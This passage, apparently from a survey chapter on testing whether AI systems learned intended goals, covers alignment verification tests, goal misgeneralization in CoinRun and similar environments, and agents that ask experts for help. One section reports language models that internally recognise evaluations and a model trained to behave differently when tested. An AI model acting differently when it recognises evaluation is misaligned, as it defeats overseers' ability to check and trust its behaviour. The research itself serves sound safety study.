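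A system with a laptop penalty of only 3 also passes, because it behaves correctly on this table. But if the detour were five times as long, it would carry the mug past the laptop, with a regret of 5. A pass is valid only for the environments that the tester used to build the test.

Brown and colleagues prove that testing a system in two specially built environments can be enough to check it for every environment with the same situations and rewards. Both tests use the choice from Amin and Singh's method, between staying on a square and gambling on the best or worst one. Suppose the tester's rescaled reward for a square is 0.6, with a tolerance of 0.05. The gamble leads to the best square 55% of the time in one environment, where the system should stay, and 65% of the time in the other, where it should gamble. A system with a reward of 0.58 passes, while one with a reward of 0.7 fails because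 it stays in both. Two environments are enough for any number of squares because the tester already knows the intended rewards and only has to check that the system's match. As before, the gamble requires jumps between squares that a real mug can't make.

If the tester can only watch what the system does, no finite number of observations can guarantee exact alignment. A system that makes a mistake 1% of the time in some situation has an 82% chance of passing 20 checks there. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which situations to check, on random grids with 50 misaligned systems. Checking situations along the paths that set-cover teaching would demonstrate was nearly perfectly accurate, though an occasional misaligned system passed. Checking one situation for each non-redundant half-space took fewer checks but let more misaligned systems through. Checking every situation where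 the choice of action mattered a lot took many more checks, and the number grew with the size of the grid.

A tester who can't write down a reward function can build a test from comparisons. Brown and colleagues collected preferences between paths in a driving simulator, then dropped pairs that differed by less than ε or were redundant. With simulated preferences, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, one of them with only six questions. With the researchers' own preferences, the best accuracy was 72%, on a set of reward functions chosen so that about half were aligned. This figure is uncertain because the researchers judged whether each reward function was aligned from a single path. A larger ε removes more questions, so fewer aligned systems fail but more misaligned ones pass.

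### Inferring a goal and pursuing it

A test can check whether the learner has inferred the intended goal or whether the trained system pursues it, and the two results can differ. In CoinRun, the researchers knew the reward function exactly, so it didn't have to be inferred, but the agents still learned to move right instead of pursuing the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar case in a 3D world, where an agent earned a reward for visiting a set of places in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow that partner. As a result, a partner that visited the places in the worst order could mislead the agent.

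| What the developer tests | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The regret bound of a plan | The plan does well enough under the listed goals | Whether the trained system follows the plan |
| The system's stated weights or preferences | Its reward model ranks the tested options correctly | Whether its actions follow that model |
| Its actions in test situations | It behaves well in those situations | What it would do elsewhere |

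The exact driving test connects preferences to actions by assuming that the system plans perfectly for a single reward function. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this.

A system may also fail a test because it pursues the wrong goal or because it is incompetent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues told these apart by scoring their agents on the proxy goal, a score they never used in training. If a mouse misses the cheese but reliably reaches the corner, it is competent and has the wrong goal. In Keys and Chests, they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. The mouse could reach at most three chests in the levels that distinguished the two goals, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was overvaluing keys.

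Occasionally a developer can tell what goal a system has learned by inspecting it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy was a small decision tree. Inspecting the tree showed that the agent hadn't learned the actual task, and the agent indeed got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. Large neural networks are much harder to inspect this way.

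Behaviour alone may never show which goal a system has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that no training strategy that relies only on behavioural feedback is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. Behavioural tests have the same limitation, because an honest system and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict give the same answers wherever the evaluator is right.

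### When the system recognises the test

Tests of behaviour also assume that the system would act the same way outside the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six language models it examined distinguish internally between test prompts and prompts from real use. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activations could separate the two, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

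A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But it also reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, and that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model being assessed seemed to recognise the evaluation.

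Passing tests can be much weaker evidence of the intended goal if a system with a different goal can recognise the tests. Suppose a system with the intended goal passes a test 95% of the time, and one with a proxy goal passes 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of the intended goal by 9.5, and five independent passes multiply them by about 77,000. But if there is a 50% chance that the system with the proxy goal recognises the whole series of tests and behaves as the testers want throughout, five passes multiply the odds by only about 1.5, and passing more tests of the same kind wouldn't raise them further.

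A failure is still strong evidence of a problem. The difficulty also doesn't arise for a CoinRun agent, which can't tell that it is in a test and would run past the coin anyway. For language models, Hua and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to adjust their model's internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside testers often lack the access to do this.

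### Situations no one can stage

Some situations never appear in a test because they are too dangerous to stage or because no one has thought of them. Good results on other tests are weak evidence of how a system will behave in them. If a system passes 300 randomly chosen tests, a developer can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of situations drawn the same way. But if the arm has never encountered a phone, the 300 passes are no evidence of what it will do near one.

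The remaining option is to have the system ask an expert when it meets something unfamiliar. This can limit the damage from ambiguity, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity before deployment.

Mistakes that can't be undone make this difficult even in theory. A system that avoids catastrophe with a probability of 99.9% at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, a learner that doesn't ask for help constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But they also show that if the expert's behaviour comes from a class simple enough to learn when mistakes are recoverable, both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero over time. This line of work measures the learner's safety against the expert's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics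 via Asking for Help* (2025), for example, requires only that a learner avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor does.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent that could ask for help in CoinRun. The researchers trained this agent with the coin at the right-hand end and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. The expert chose the next action whenever the first agent was too uncertain about it.

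Any amount of help was better than none, but the agent asked at the wrong times. It rarely asked when it reached the coin, and made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. Asking at random did significantly better, probably because some of the requests came early enough to help.

False alarms were also frequent. The researchers set each threshold from the agent's uncertainty on ordinary levels, for example so that it would ask for help on 20% of steps there without needing it. With the coin in random places, the agent also asked on about 20% of steps, so moving the coin hardly changed how often it asked.

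Trinh and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for images unlike those in training. When it used the agent's internal representation of the image, it did about as well as asking at random, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin. To find out why, they trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask, which a developer couldn't do in practice.

| What the program sees | Steps where it asks, coin present | Steps where it asks, coin absent |
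|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The program that received the image asked when the coin appeared. The other asked near ledges, where coins often were, apparently because the agent's representation didn't include the coin. An agent that has learned to ignore the coin can't use its own uncertainty to detect that the coin has moved. The arm has the same problem if it has learned N, because a laptop against the wall wouldn't make it more uncertain. A detector for unfamiliar images might react to the laptop, but it might also react to a new tablecloth.

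Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended these tests to 23 methods and 19 environments, and let the agent take back control after asking. They trained more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to ask. No method was consistently best, and all performed much worse than the best possible policy.

They also found a way to choose among such policies before any expert is available. A deliberately undertrained copy of the agent does the training tasks, and the fully trained agent acts as the expert. This worked well, but it requires a rough estimate of how badly the agent will do in the new environment, which a developer may not have.

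In the CoinRun experiment, each piece of expert advice applied to a single step and the agent learned nothing from it, so it would need the same help again on the next level. A learner that treated each answer as a new demonstration could use it to rule out candidate goals, but it would resolve the ambiguity only after deployment, and only in situations where it asked for help.
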